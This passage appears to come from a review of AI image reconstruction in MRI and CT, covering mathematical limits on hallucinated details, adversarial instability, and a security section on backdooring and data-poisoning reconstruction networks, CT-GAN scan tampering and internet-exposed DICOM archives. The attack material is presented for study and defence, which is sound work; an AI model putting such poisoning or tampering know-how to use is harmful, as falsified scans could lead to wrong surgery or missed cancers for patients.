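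Gottschling and colleagues also argue that these failures "are not rare events", but what they prove is weaker. Under the conditions of the accuracy and stability theorem, random noise has a nonzero probability of causing a large error or a hallucination, but that probability could be one in a billion. They also show that the probability can be arbitrarily close to 1 for certain Gaussian noise with a small mean. Centring the noise on a harmful perturbation achieves this, whereas engineers usually model scanner noise as having a mean of zero. A further theorem covers noise with a very small spread, but it requires stricter conditions and a growing number of measurements.

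Their experiment with ordinary noise is more relevant to practice. Zero-mean Gaussian noise caused a network called DeepMRI-net to remove a feature from an image reconstructed from a third of k-space, and the result looked realistic. This confirms that a hallucination can occur without an attacker, but it is a single example.

Under certain conditions, these theorems do not apply to conventional methods. If the scanner's sampling pattern is suitable and two images both meet compressed sensing's assumption about wavelet coefficients, the difference between them cannot lie close to the null space, so the two-patient dilemma does not arise. This protection depends on the patient's image meeting the assumption. An image with a faint, irregular lesion may not, and the method may then smooth the lesion away. Gottschling and colleagues acknowledge that experiments have found instabilities in conventional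 methods too, though arguably less dramatic ones.

### How large a false detail can be

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026), which Hansen co-authored, continues the same research programme, moving from whether false details exist to how large they are. An inverse problem is any task of working back from measurements to their cause, as in image reconstruction.

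Their framework needs a model of the scanner, an upper limit ε on the size of the noise, and a "model set" containing every image that could belong to a real patient. For a given measurement y, the feasible set is the part of the model set that could have produced it:

F(y) = {x in the model set : ‖Ax − y‖ < ε}

The diameter of this set is the greatest distance between any two images in it. It measures how much two patients' images could differ and still give the same scan data. The worst-case kernel size is the largest such diameter over all possible measurements.

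In the two-pixel example, if there is no noise and the only possibilities are the healthy patient and the patient with the lesion, the feasible set for a reading of 10 is {(5,5), (9,1)}. The two images differ by 4 in each pixel, so the set's diameter is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7.

A method is realistic if its images always belong to the model set, and consistent if they always match the measurements to within the noise. If a method has both properties, its image and the patient's true image both lie in the feasible set, so the distance between them cannot exceed the set's diameter. Such a method therefore cannot add or remove a detail larger than the worst-case kernel size.

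Any method that returns a single image must also be wrong by at least half the diameter for some true image in the feasible set. In the example, that is about 2.8, the error of the compromise image (7,3). Iagaru and colleagues prove that a realistic method will hallucinate at sizes up to half the diameter if its output barely changes with noise, or if it is consistent and its answers for one scan are all close together. The result applies to conventional methods with a total-variation penalty as much as to diffusion models. Compressed sensing offers protection because a suitable sampling pattern makes the feasible sets small.

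This result would not apply to a method that returned both (5,5) and (9,1), since those answers are far apart. For other methods, the remedy is to shrink the feasible set, for example by measuring one of the two pixels separately. Iagaru and colleagues note that adding noise during training, which can improve stability, does not protect against this kind of hallucination.

They also worked out exactly when a false detail carries over. For a realistic and consistent method, the detail d must be almost invisible, with a trace in the measurements of at most 2ε. The method will then add d to the image of a patient x, over a chosen range of noise, if and only if it meets two conditions on the image x + d:

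- for at least one value of the noise, it reproduces x + d exactly;
- for every value in the range, its error on x + d is at most η, where η is no more than half the size of d.

The noise in these conditions includes a small shift that offsets the detail's faint trace in the measurements. The conditions amount to excessive accuracy on an image the scanner cannot distinguish from the patient's. The earlier theorem showed that these conditions are sufficient for detail transfer, and this one shows that they are also necessary. Because this theorem refers to the reconstructed image x + d rather than the patient's true image, researchers can use it as a starting point for practical tests.

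Noise widens the feasible set even when the sampling stays the same. Iagaru and colleagues trained one type of network to enlarge small images of handwritten digits at three noise levels. Without noise, no two digits in the collection gave identical small images, so the kernel size was zero. The researchers found no hallucinations in 100 test images at this level, and the network sharpened even digits they had left out of its training. Hallucinations appeared at the middle noise level and became more frequent and severe at the highest. The same reasoning should apply to low-dose CT, even if the scanner measures from every angle.

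### A cyst that the scanner could not see

Iagaru and colleagues tested whether medically recognisable details can hide in this way, using more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI, a public collection of raw MRI data. They converted the multi-coil scans into simulated single-coil scans and kept about one-eighth of k-space, including the 22 central lines. They then reconstructed the images with a U-Net, a common type of image-to-image network.

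They first looked for two real scans with measurements so similar that noise could account for the difference, but found none. Such pairs may be rare among real patients, or 16,500 slices may just be too few to contain one. Brain anatomy varies in so many ways that two scans are unlikely to match everywhere except for one lesion.

The researchers therefore built the pairs themselves. They copied a detail from one patient's scan, removed the part the simulated scanner could measure, and blended the rest into another patient's scan. The edited scan gave almost the same measurements as its unedited version.

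Researchers added blood vessels to one image and removed them from another. In a third they replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, and in a fourth they added a pineal cyst, a fluid-filled sac on a small gland deep in the brain. All four edited images looked realistic, and the pasted details closely resembled the originals. None of the changes appeared in the reconstructions made by a U-Net, a type of neural network, which generally looked like the unedited scans. If a real patient had had that cyst, the reconstruction would not have shown it.

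The important finding is that the cyst still looked like a cyst after the researchers removed everything the scanner could measure. The network's failure to show the cyst is unsurprising, because its input had hardly changed and no other method could have done better from that input alone.

A mass behaved differently because much of its signal fell in the part of k-space that the scanner measured. Removing that part changed the mass's appearance considerably, and Iagaru and colleagues could not decide whether the result still looked like a possible patient. They conclude that a consistent method could not have invented the original mass from these measurements. A patient who really had the mass would have produced noticeably different data. The likely reason is that the scan fully sampled the centre of k-space, which holds the coarse features of an image.

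No radiologists judged whether the edited images were realistic, and five examples cannot establish a rate. But the examples do suggest that hidden detail can include features named in radiology textbooks, at least at eightfold undersampling with a single coil.

### Separating the measured part of an error from the rest

A group without ties to Hansen's had already developed a way to locate errors of this kind. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, split every image x into a measured part and a null-space part:

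x_meas = A⁺Ax  and  x_null = x − A⁺Ax

A⁺, the pseudoinverse of A, reconstructs an image from the measurements without adding anything from the null space. For a single-coil MRI scan, this means filling the gaps in k-space with zeros and applying the inverse Fourier transform. In the two-pixel example, both patients have the measured part (5,5), while the null-space part is (0,0) for the healthy patient and (4,−4) for the patient with the lesion. When noise is a concern, Bhadra and colleagues also include in the null space any change that the scanner registers too weakly for stable recovery.

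They then define two "hallucination maps", which show where in the image a method's assumptions have caused errors. The map for the measured part compares the reconstruction with A⁺y and does not require the true image. A data-consistency step can correct these errors. The map for the null-space part subtracts the true null-space part from the reconstructed one, so it requires a reference image. The null-space map is the one to examine for a method that already enforces data consistency.

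The null-space map does not treat added and missing details alike, because it ignores any pixel where the reconstruction's own null-space part is zero. Bhadra and colleagues defined it this way because they did not want to say a method had hallucinated when it had added nothing. If a program draws (9,1) for the healthy patient, the map correctly shows (4,−4). If it draws (5,5) for the patient with the lesion, the map is blank even though the lesion has gone. A trained network will seldom leave the null-space part at exactly zero, so this gap may matter little in practice.

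Bhadra and colleagues tried the maps on simulated single-coil brain scans at threefold undersampling. They trained a U-Net on 2,500 images of adult brains, then tested it on 69 more adult images and on 69 images of children, which came from a study of epilepsy surgery and from different scanners. They compared it with a conventional method that penalises total variation (the sum of the jumps between neighbouring pixels) and with a "deep image prior", a network fitted only to the measurements of the scan being reconstructed. The table gives the median structural similarity (SSIM) within the regions that the null-space maps highlighted. An SSIM of 1 means that two images match perfectly.

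| Test images | U-Net | Total variation | Deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, similar to the training images | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children, from other scanners | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

On adults, the trained network filled in the null space much better than the two methods that had learned nothing from other patients, and it recovered fine structures that they smoothed away. On children, this advantage almost disappeared, and in one example the U-Net produced distinct false structures that were absent from the other two reconstructions. Learned knowledge of anatomy can therefore help when the patient resembles those in the training set. The experiment changed the age group, disease and scanner together, so it cannot show which caused the decline.

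The maps also help identify what caused a false structure. In one adult scan, all three methods produced the same false structure, which appeared in an ordinary error map but not in the null-space map. It came from an error that the researchers had introduced into the measurements, so replacing the network would not have removed it.

### Realistic images and accurate ones

The two-pixel example also shows why a method that produces convincing images may be less accurate. Suppose that half the patients with a reading of 10 are healthy and half have the lesion. The compromise (7,3), which matches neither group, has a squared error of 2² + 2² = 8 for every patient. A program that always draws one of the two realistic images has no error for half the patients and a squared error of 4² + 4² = 32 for the rest. Its average squared error is 16, twice that of the compromise.

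The errors also differ in kind. With (7,3), every patient gets a slightly wrong image that might prompt a radiologist to ask for another scan, whereas with (9,1), half the patients get a perfect image and the other half get one showing a convincing lesion they do not have. Training a network to minimise average squared error pushes it towards a compromise like (7,3), which looks like blur in a real scan. Training it to produce images indistinguishable from real ones pushes it towards a sharp guess like (9,1).

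A 2018 paper by Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli established a general trade-off between perceptual quality and distortion. Iagaru and colleagues cite it as suggesting that striving for realistic images inherently increases the risk of hallucinations.

In their experiments, networks fell at different points along this trade-off. They created 2,000 pairs of brain images by replacing the central ventricle, and analysed the 1,686 pairs whose measurements and reconstructions passed similarity checks. The U-Net's worst error within a pair was usually of the same order as the theoretical minimum, half the distance between the two images, but rarely as low. Its reconstruction typically matched neither ventricle. In a separate test on satellite photographs, a diffusion model came close to the minimum, apparently by producing a less sharp image near the middle of the feasible set, although generative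 models can produce very sharp images.

Granstedt and colleagues warn that a network's output can lead readers to overestimate an image's diagnostic value when the underlying measurements are poor. They also cite the data processing inequality, a rule of information theory by which no processing can restore information the scanner failed to record. Hospitals therefore have less reason to treat image-quality ratings as evidence of safety.

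### What remains unknown about ordinary hospital scans

If two patients whose true images differ would give the same measurements, no reconstruction method that returns one image can be right for both. This mathematical result does not establish how often such differences would change a diagnosis.

This is probably less common in hospitals than in these experiments. Iagaru and colleagues used eightfold undersampling, whereas factors of 2 to 4 were routine before AI reconstruction. Like Bhadra and colleagues, they also simulated a single coil, whereas clinical scanners use several, which shrinks the null space. Bhadra and colleagues expect hallucinations to be minimal or absent when the null-space part of the image is small, because the method then has little to fill in.

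However, an image can contain false detail even at a moderate acceleration factor. Gottschling and colleagues reproduce a multi-coil example from the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a public competition, in which the network XPDNet produced a realistic false feature at fourfold acceleration. Another method might have reconstructed the same data correctly, so the example does not show that the error was unavoidable. The theorems set a limit only on the errors that missing measurements make unavoidable, and networks can make other errors as well.

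The upper bound is also hard to use because calculating the kernel size requires the complete set of images that real patients could have, which nobody has. Any finite collection of scans leaves out some possible images, so it tends to underestimate the diameter of a feasible set. Half of such an estimate is still a valid lower bound on the worst-case error, but the full estimate is not a safe upper bound. Some errors in the ventricle experiment exceeded it.

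A more direct approach would be to take many confirmed lesions, apply the coil arrangements and sampling patterns that hospitals use, and calculate how much of each lesion remains in the measured part of the image. Iagaru and colleagues did something close to this for one cyst and one mass, at eightfold undersampling. A similar calculation across many lesions at twofold, fourfold and sixfold acceleration, broken down by lesion size and type, would show which diagnoses depend on what the network has learned from other people's scans.

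## The case that the reconstruction step is a target for attack

The theorems about missing measurements concern accidental errors, but security researchers study deliberate ones. Hospitals mostly treat the security of scans as a matter of keeping outsiders from seeing them. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, complained that this neglects integrity, the assurance that nobody has changed a scan. Copying a scan violates the patient's privacy without affecting the diagnosis, but altering it may lead a surgeon to operate on a healthy lung or leave a tumour untreated.

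Renato Cuocolo, a radiologist at the University of Salerno, applied this argument to generative AI at the European Congress of Radiology (ECR) in March 2026 and named image reconstruction among the targets. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*, he reasoned that anyone who can corrupt the process that generates an image can corrupt the diagnosis.

### Points of entry along the imaging route

A threat model sets out what an attacker could reach, what they could change and how the changes could be detected. Mirsky and colleagues drew one up for the hospital network, from the scanner's workstation to the radiologist's screen. The table extends this analysis back to the raw data and the training of the reconstruction network.

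| Point on the route | Access an attacker needs | What could change | What trace would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The scanner or its reconstruction computer | One patient's image, which would still agree with the falsified measurements | Login records on the scanner; a repeat scan that disagrees |
| Network weights and updates | The manufacturer's update system, or a service login on the scanner | Every image the network makes, or only chosen ones | A file that differs from the manufacturer's copy, unless that copy is corrupt too |
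| Training data | A role at the developer or at a hospital that supplies it with scans | The network's response to inputs the attacker has chosen | The poisoned examples, if the developer kept them and can find them |
| Enhancement server | The hospital network, or the supplier's remote access | Any part of any image that passes through | The unenhanced series, if the hospital keeps it |
| Finished image in transit or storage | The hospital network, a workstation or an unprotected archive | Any part of the image, or the name and date attached to it | Other copies of the scan; the archive's access log |

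Insiders already have some of the access an attack needs. Mirsky and colleagues cite a 2018 Verizon report that attributed 56% of cyberattacks on health care to internal threats. They also list possible motives, including sabotaging a rival's research, forcing a politician out of office, extortion and murder. Insurance fraud is perhaps the most ordinary motive. A patient could have a false spinal fracture added to their own scan to support a disability claim, which would be easier to do at a small clinic than at a hospital. Suppliers matter mainly because one corrupted update would reach every hospital that installed it.

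### Tampering before the image exists

Data consistency does not protect against false raw data, because the network checks its image against those same data. Conventional reconstruction has the same weakness. If a patient's raw data are replaced with those of someone who has a tumour, the image will show a tumour. AI reconstruction adds a subtler risk. Buğday and colleagues found that tiny changes to raw MRI data, computed for a particular network, can make that network add a false detail chosen by the attacker.

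An attacker can also hide a signal in raw data that targets a program used later in the imaging process. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, tested this on chest CT scans of 104 patients with COVID-19 and 56 without. They trained a diagnostic network on data that included scans with a faint pattern, called a trigger, added to the sinogram. This gave the network a backdoor, meaning that it behaved normally on scans without the trigger but gave the attacker's chosen answer on scans with it.

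The network classified 99.18% of untouched images correctly, against 99.83% for one trained only on clean data. When the trigger was present, it gave the attacker's chosen answer 98.38% of the time. The images, reconstructed by filtered backprojection, still looked normal, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.98. An older type of trigger worked about as often but degraded the images, reducing the SSIM to 0.62.

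Yang and colleagues write that a hacker would need access only to the scanner or to the data leaving it. This understates the difficulty, because someone must also have put the trigger into the diagnostic network's training data. Yang and colleagues also appear to have divided the scans by image rather than by patient, so similar slices from one person may have been in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the network's measured accuracy. A radiologist looking at the images would still see the patient's real anatomy, so the attack would do most harm where scans are processed without human supervision.

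### Poisoned networks and false updates

An attacker could try to poison a reconstruction network's training data so that the network adds or hides tumours. Cuocolo calls the result a "sleeping agent". It works properly in 99% of cases but inserts or hides disease when a scan has a particular patient number, scanner tag or noise pattern. Ordinary testing would probably miss it, because the test scans would not contain the trigger.

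*When Does Backdoor Attack Succeed in Image Reconstruction?* (2022) was the first study to try backdoor attacks on reconstruction networks. The simple triggers that fool classifiers worked poorly, but poisoned data computed by an optimisation method worked significantly better. One likely reason is that a backdoored classifier has to change only a single answer, whereas a backdoored reconstruction network has to produce a whole image with one convincing error in it.

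Later research has focused mainly on general image processing. *I2I Backdoor* (2024) examines networks for tasks such as denoising and super-resolution, while *BadSR* (2025) and *BadRefSR* (2025) focus on super-resolution. AI enhancement performs the same tasks on medical images, so these attacks may also work there. However, no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have put a backdoor into a network that reconstructs medical scans.

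An attacker might need only a small number of poisoned images. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* cites evidence that about 200 to 400 are enough, whether a network trains on 10,000 images or a million. The paper attributes this to the network being trained on each image several times. With 250 poisoned images and three to five rounds of training, the network is shown the trigger 750 to 1,250 times, no matter how many clean images are in the training set. For a training set the size of SwiftMR's, about three million slices, 300 images would be 0.01% of the total. But these figures may not hold for reconstruction networks, because the simple attacks worked poorly on them.

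A strict data-consistency step would also limit a poisoned network, because most of any false structure would have to lie in the null space. But someone able to replace the software could remove that step. Hospitals usually receive these networks with their training frozen, so the file on the scanner should stay the same between official updates, and comparing it with the manufacturer's copy would expose a substitution. The comparison would not detect corruption in the official update itself.

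*MicroDicom DICOM Viewer* (2025), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that one version of this image viewer did not adequately verify the server that supplied its updates. An attacker in the right position on the network could have used this flaw to alter the update traffic. MicroDicom only displays images, but the same flaw in a reconstruction product would put its neural network at risk.

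Cuocolo explains in AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* that developers cannot patch a poisoned network like ordinary software. They have to retrain, reinstall and revalidate it, which he expects to cost about ten times as much as a normal patch.

An intruder on an enhancement server could tamper with images without poisoning anything. The server routinely changes images, so if a nodule disappeared there, investigators might blame an ordinary error by the neural network. Cuocolo uses the term "hallucination attack" both when denoising accidentally removes a small lesion and when someone plants false evidence in the archive. Without the original series, a hospital might never find out whether a change was accidental or deliberate.

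### The CT-GAN experiments

The best-known demonstration of tampering changed CT images after reconstruction. In 2019, with a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues entered its radiology department at night and connected a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the network. Connecting it took 30 seconds, and they could then control it from a waiting room about 20 metres away.

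They tested the connection by scanning a medical dummy. The scanner sent the images over the network twice, and the device could read both copies, although one was supposed to be encrypted. Within ten minutes, the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff. The company that supplied the archive software, which had over 2,000 installations, said its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because encryption was not common practice.

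In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether altered scans would deceive radiologists. They trained two generative networks on chest scans from a public collection, one to add lung nodules and one to remove them. Each network replaced a small block of the scan with generated tissue that fitted the surrounding anatomy. Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then read 80 scans, without knowing that the researchers had added cancer to 30 and removed it from another 30. Lung cancer screening software that had won a $1 million competition in 2017 analysed the same scans.

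After the researchers told the radiologists about the attack, the radiologists read 20 more scans, half of which were altered. The table shows how often an altered scan led to a wrong diagnosis.

| Change to the scan | Radiologists, unwarned | Radiologists, warned | Screening software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 89 of 90 readings | 60% or 70% | 30 of 30 patients |
| Cancer removed | 81 of 90 readings | 87% or 90% | 26 of 30 patients |

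The paper gives two different sets of figures for the warned trial, which had only 15 readings of each kind. Its introduction also gives the unwarned result for removed cancers as 94%, but the patient-level counts come to 90%. On any of these figures, most of the alterations deceived the radiologists. The radiologists read the 20 untouched scans in the first trial almost perfectly, so their errors were not due to poor reading.

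Warning the radiologists helped more with added cancers than with removed ones. One radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several fakes, but the group also raised many false alarms. In the unwarned trial, the radiologists agreed that about a third of the patients with added cancer needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all needed some follow-up.

Cruder tampering was much easier to spot. When the researchers pasted real nodules from other patients into ten healthy scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fake, but also rejected three of ten authentic scans. Tools for making convincing images have improved since then. *The Real Deal on Synthetic Images* (Zimmer, 2026) mentions a March 2026 study in which radiologists could not easily tell AI-generated X-rays from real ones.

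Three readers are too few for a precise estimate of how often such an attack would succeed. In a clinic, an earlier scan or a biopsy might also contradict the false image. But Mirsky and colleagues argue that some attackers would not need the deception to last. For example, a frightened candidate might withdraw from an election before further tests ruled out the cancer.

Better scanners alone would not secure the network. Suzanne Schwartz of the FDA notes in AuntMinnie's *AI malware deceives radiologists with fake tumors on CT* (2019) that many hospitals cannot afford more secure equipment or still rely on 20-year-old infrastructure.

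### Archives that answer strangers

Mirsky and colleagues had to enter the building, but some imaging systems can be reached over the internet. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, searched for such systems in January 2026. About 39% of the apparent DICOM systems they found were probably decoys or other false results. That left 3,979 that used no encryption and accepted connections without requiring credentials. Of these, 1,551 ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely.

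For ethical reasons, the team tested only whether the systems would respond and did not try to read or store images. The DICOM standard includes a command for storing images but does not require systems to check who is allowed to use it. Yaben and colleagues therefore presume that an outsider could add falsified scans to many of the systems. They could identify only 256 of the 3,979 systems as known PACS products. The rest included viewers, printers, imaging devices and custom servers, so the total is not a count of hospital archives.

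In October 2025, Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues went further and requested a single patient record from each system, checking only whether the request succeeded (*Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, 2026). The request succeeded on 1,780 DICOM services. This is stronger evidence of a privacy breach, but it does not show that the services would have accepted a false image. The security company Rapid7 found more than 30 exposed systems in the UK, and cautions in *Your MRI is Online* (2026) that reaching a system does not necessarily give access to the whole archive.

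Many owners do not use the protections they have. *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves's study for the security vendor Trend Micro, examined 3,627 exposed servers in late 2025. Only five used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM traffic, although encryption can also run on other ports. Another 321 ran a version of the OsiriX viewer from 2009.

New flaws also keep appearing in up-to-date software. DCMTK, a free toolkit built into many DICOM products, was the most common software that Yaben and colleagues identified. They found 420 systems running its latest version, which turned out a few months later to have a flaw that let attackers run their own code. Another 700 systems had not fixed a comparable flaw made public in 2022. BeyondMachines' *Critical Orthanc DICOM Server Vulnerabilities Expose Healthcare Systems to RCE and DoS* reports nine flaws in Orthanc, a free imaging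 server, some of which let an attacker take over the server by sending a malicious file. WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) CISA ICS Advisories, Additional Alerts, Updates, and Bulletins* (2026) lists further notices that CISA issued in June 2026 about a DICOM library and a viewer.

These reports concern archives, viewers and the libraries they use, and none describes a flaw in a scanner's reconstruction network. They are more relevant to enhancement servers, which also have to exchange DICOM files and may use the same libraries.

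There is little sign that attackers use these openings to change images. Brüggemann and colleagues ran a decoy server for nine months and recorded 3,425 DICOM requests. Over 87% only tested the connection, another 12% searched for records, and about ten did anything else. Yaben and colleagues also found that most visitors to their decoys only tested the connection. They suspect that skilled attackers recognised the decoys and left, so the logs cannot show what those attackers would do on a real system.

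### Whether an attacker would bother with images

John Mongan, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks the danger is exaggerated. He told Zimmer that he knew of no breach involving medical images in his 15 years there. He argued that an intruder with enough access to change images could do far more damage with less effort, for example by altering radiology reports or the electronic health record. Bradley Erickson of the Mayo Clinic agreed that hacking the health record would be a much more effective way to cause harm, though he thought someone already inside the network could probably impersonate a scanner without much difficulty.

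Brüggemann and colleagues provide some support for this view. They found 917 internet-facing services that used HL7, the messaging standard hospital systems use to exchange and update patient records. Only 14 showed any sign of checking who had sent or should receive a message. The researchers did not try to change any data, but concluded that an attacker probably could on almost all of the services. An attacker could send a false diagnosis or drug dose this way without having to produce a convincing image.

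The major attacks on hospitals have also been simpler. In 2021, ransomware hit all 54 acute hospitals of the Irish health service, and radiologists had to write reports by hand. The attackers blocked access to data and did not need to falsify any. Neither the sceptics nor the security researchers cite a confirmed case of someone altering a real patient's scan to cause a false diagnosis. Such a case could escape notice, because few hospitals can prove that a stored image is the one the scanner made. DICOM allows digital signatures for this purpose, but in 2019 Mirsky and colleagues had not seen any PACS using them.

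At the ECR session, four months before Zimmer's article appeared, Cuocolo described an attack that would make altering images worthwhile for an attacker. An extortionist corrupts a small part of an archive and then, in the words of MedicalExpo e-Magazine's *Do No Harm* (2026), tells the hospital to "pay to know which images you can trust". A few altered scans could cast doubt on all the others. Mirsky and colleagues had described much the same scheme in 2019. But the scheme remains hypothetical, and an extortionist could do the same with written reports, so it does not fully answer Mongan and Erickson.

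A stronger reason to target the image is that other people use it to check the report. A surgeon or second radiologist who opens the scan may notice if only the report was changed. But if someone changes the scan before the first reading, the report will agree with it, and a second opinion based on the same scan may repeat the error. The extra effort of changing the scan could be worthwhile for insurance fraud or an attack on one person, particularly for an insider who already has access. The sceptics are probably right that images are a poor target for an attacker who wants to disrupt a hospital.

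Cuocolo's final safeguard is the radiologist, who should check AI findings against the "raw pixels" of the image. This works when a program has only drawn a mark on a genuine scan. It offers much less protection if someone has tampered with the reconstruction, because the corrupted network produced the pixels the radiologist would check.

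## Is AI reconstruction less stable than the methods it replaces?

False raw data can mislead any reconstruction method, but it is less clear whether changes too small to notice can also do harm. Critics argue that neural networks produce sharper images by sacrificing stability, the property that similar measurements give similar images. Other researchers find them about as stable as conventional methods. Stability matters even without an attack, because noise, movement and faulty equipment also change the measurements.

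Researchers usually test stability with adversarial perturbations. For a given scan and reconstruction method, a program searches for the small change to the input that most damages the reconstructed image.

### Three tests of six networks

The dispute took shape when Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI*, tested four published MRI networks and two for CT. Several of them also worked on the theorems about missing measurements. They ran three tests:

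- **Tiny perturbations.** A program searched for a barely visible change to the image that would greatly alter the network's reconstruction.
- **Small structural changes.** The researchers added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to scans, as stand-ins for details such as a small tumour, and checked whether they survived reconstruction.
- **More measurements.** They gave each network more data than it had trained with, which ought to improve the image.

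| Network | Scan type and sampling | Tiny perturbations | Added symbols | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | Heart MRI, 33% of k-space | Unstable | Preserved | Better image |
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI, 60% | Unstable | Preserved | Cannot use them |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI with 15 coils, 15% | Unstable | Partly degraded | No improvement |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 angles | Moderately unstable | Not reported | Worse image |
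| Ell 50 | CT, 50 angles | Not reported | Lost | Worse image |
| DAGAN | Brain MRI, 20% | Not reported | Badly blurred | Worse image |

The smallest perturbation of Deep MRI was invisible, yet it produced an artifact that a doctor could mistake for anatomy. Larger ones distorted the image so badly that a doctor would reject it. With AUTOMAP, a heart symbol in a brain scan faded away as the perturbation grew, leaving what looked like an ordinary noisy scan. Ell 50's failure to reproduce letters is less surprising, because it had trained only on pictures of ellipses.

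Antun and colleagues gave the same perturbed measurements to a conventional method based on compressed sensing, and its images hardly changed. They concluded that deep learning typically produces unstable reconstruction methods. However, they had computed every perturbation for a network and none for the conventional method, so the comparison favoured the latter.

### Attacking the conventional methods too

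Later the same year, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, computed perturbations for both neural networks and a conventional method, total-variation minimisation. They trained more than 25 networks and tested them on simple signals, handwritten digits, drawings of ellipses and fastMRI knee scans. In every setting, they found networks at least as robust as total variation, measured by overall image error.

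Perturbations of up to 3% caused almost no visible error in the networks' images of the ellipses, which were reconstructed from simulated MRI measurements. At the highest perturbation level, false ellipses appeared. Total variation produced the same false ellipses from those perturbed measurements, because the perturbation, not the network, had in effect added them to the data. Perturbations computed for total variation had little effect on the networks' images.

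*Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) found a similar pattern on ten multi-coil knee images at fourfold acceleration. The researchers computed perturbations against each of four methods and tested every perturbation on all four. The U-Net and compressed sensing were each vulnerable to perturbations computed for them, but were damaged much less by those computed for the other. This explains the observations of Antun and colleagues without implying that conventional methods are safer.

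Darestani and colleagues declined to rank the methods by robustness because the search for the worst perturbation can get stuck before finding it. A method may therefore look robust only because the search failed.

The researchers also tested the methods on different kinds of scans, without an attacker. Methods tuned on the fastMRI knee scans lost a similar amount of image quality on knee scans from Stanford, and the same happened when they were moved between knees and brains. Compressed sensing lost quality too, because researchers choose its settings using example scans. On 22 knee images with marked abnormalities, E2E-VarNet, an unrolled network, reproduced the small features most accurately, and compressed sensing reproduced them least accurately. But networks trained on knees left aliasing in some brain images, and the researchers had to adjust the resolution of the Stanford data to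 test E2E-VarNet on it fairly. In the earlier experiment on children's brains, a U-Net lost almost all its advantage over conventional methods, so the similar losses found here may not hold for every network or change in patients.

Hospitals also rely on parallel imaging, a conventional technique that uses the differences between receiver coils to fill gaps in k-space. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations*, tested two forms of it, SENSE and GRAPPA, along with multi-coil compressed sensing, on 15-coil knee scans at fourfold acceleration. The perturbation changed each pixel of the zero-filled starting image by at most 1/255 of the brightest value, about one grey level on an ordinary screen. They computed it for SENSE alone, but all three methods visibly failed.

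The instability comes from the physics as well as the software. When coils record similar signals, some changes to the image barely affect the data. A method that reconstructs the image from the data has to amplify these small differences, which also amplifies any perturbation. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in an unrolled network. Its trained part left the perturbed image almost unchanged, but a single data-consistency step visibly degraded it.

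This seems to contradict Genzel and colleagues, who found that data consistency could make networks more robust. The results probably differ because Genzel and colleagues simulated one coil and made a small correction in each round, whereas Zhang and colleagues used many coils and solved the full multi-coil equation in each data-consistency step. Zhang and colleagues published only example images, with no failure rates.

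*Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a systematic review, describes instability as unavoidable in many cases of AI reconstruction, but recommends similar caution for AI and conventional acceleration.

### Why the experiments disagree

Researchers limit the size of a perturbation in different ways, so attacks described as "small" can be quite different. Antun and colleagues used a program that balanced damage against size, and they judged by eye whether the change was visible. Genzel and colleagues limited the perturbation to a fixed percentage of the total signal, which can be concentrated in a few measurements or spread over many. Other groups cap the change to each pixel or each k-space sample. A cap on k-space samples allows the same change at the outer edge, where the signal is weak and carries fine detail, as at the centre, where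 it is strong.

The choice of error measure also matters, because an average over the whole image can stay low while one spot changes completely. In *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI*, Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2022) therefore searched for perturbations that would damage a small area. These perturbations produced bright false spikes in total-variation reconstructions of simulated ellipses.

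They could also explain the height of the spikes. Suppose a scan collects m of n possible measurements, and take a false spot one pixel wide with a brightness of 1. The part of the spot that the scanner would register, turned back into an image, is a faint pattern no brighter than m/n at any pixel. Under suitable conditions, compressed sensing recovers simple images exactly, including the image with the spot. Adding the faint pattern to the data is therefore enough to make the method draw the whole spot, an amplification of at least

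1 / (m/n) = n/m

With one-sixth of the measurements, the spot is at least six times as bright as the pattern that caused it. The same accuracy that makes compressed sensing attractive also produces the false spot, as in the detail-transfer theorem. The table shows the average amplification across 50 test images at sixfold undersampling.

| Perturbation, as a share of the signal | Total variation | Network with a physics-based first step | Fully learned network |
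|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 1% | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| 2% | 5.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 4% | 6.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The networks amplified large perturbations much less, but they had no advantage for perturbations of 1% or less, which are the hardest to notice. A spike also looks less like disease than a network's typical false feature does. Alaifari and colleagues say the network's kind of error is arguably worse, though it is severe only at relatively high noise levels.

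Differences in training explain some of the remaining disagreement. Genzel and colleagues trained two copies of one network on handwritten digits, adding random noise to the measurements for one copy only. The error of the copy trained without noise rose sharply when the perturbation reached about 15%. They suspect that training without noise is part of the reason the networks Antun and colleagues tested were unstable. It cannot be the whole explanation, because AUTOMAP was trained with added noise and still failed.

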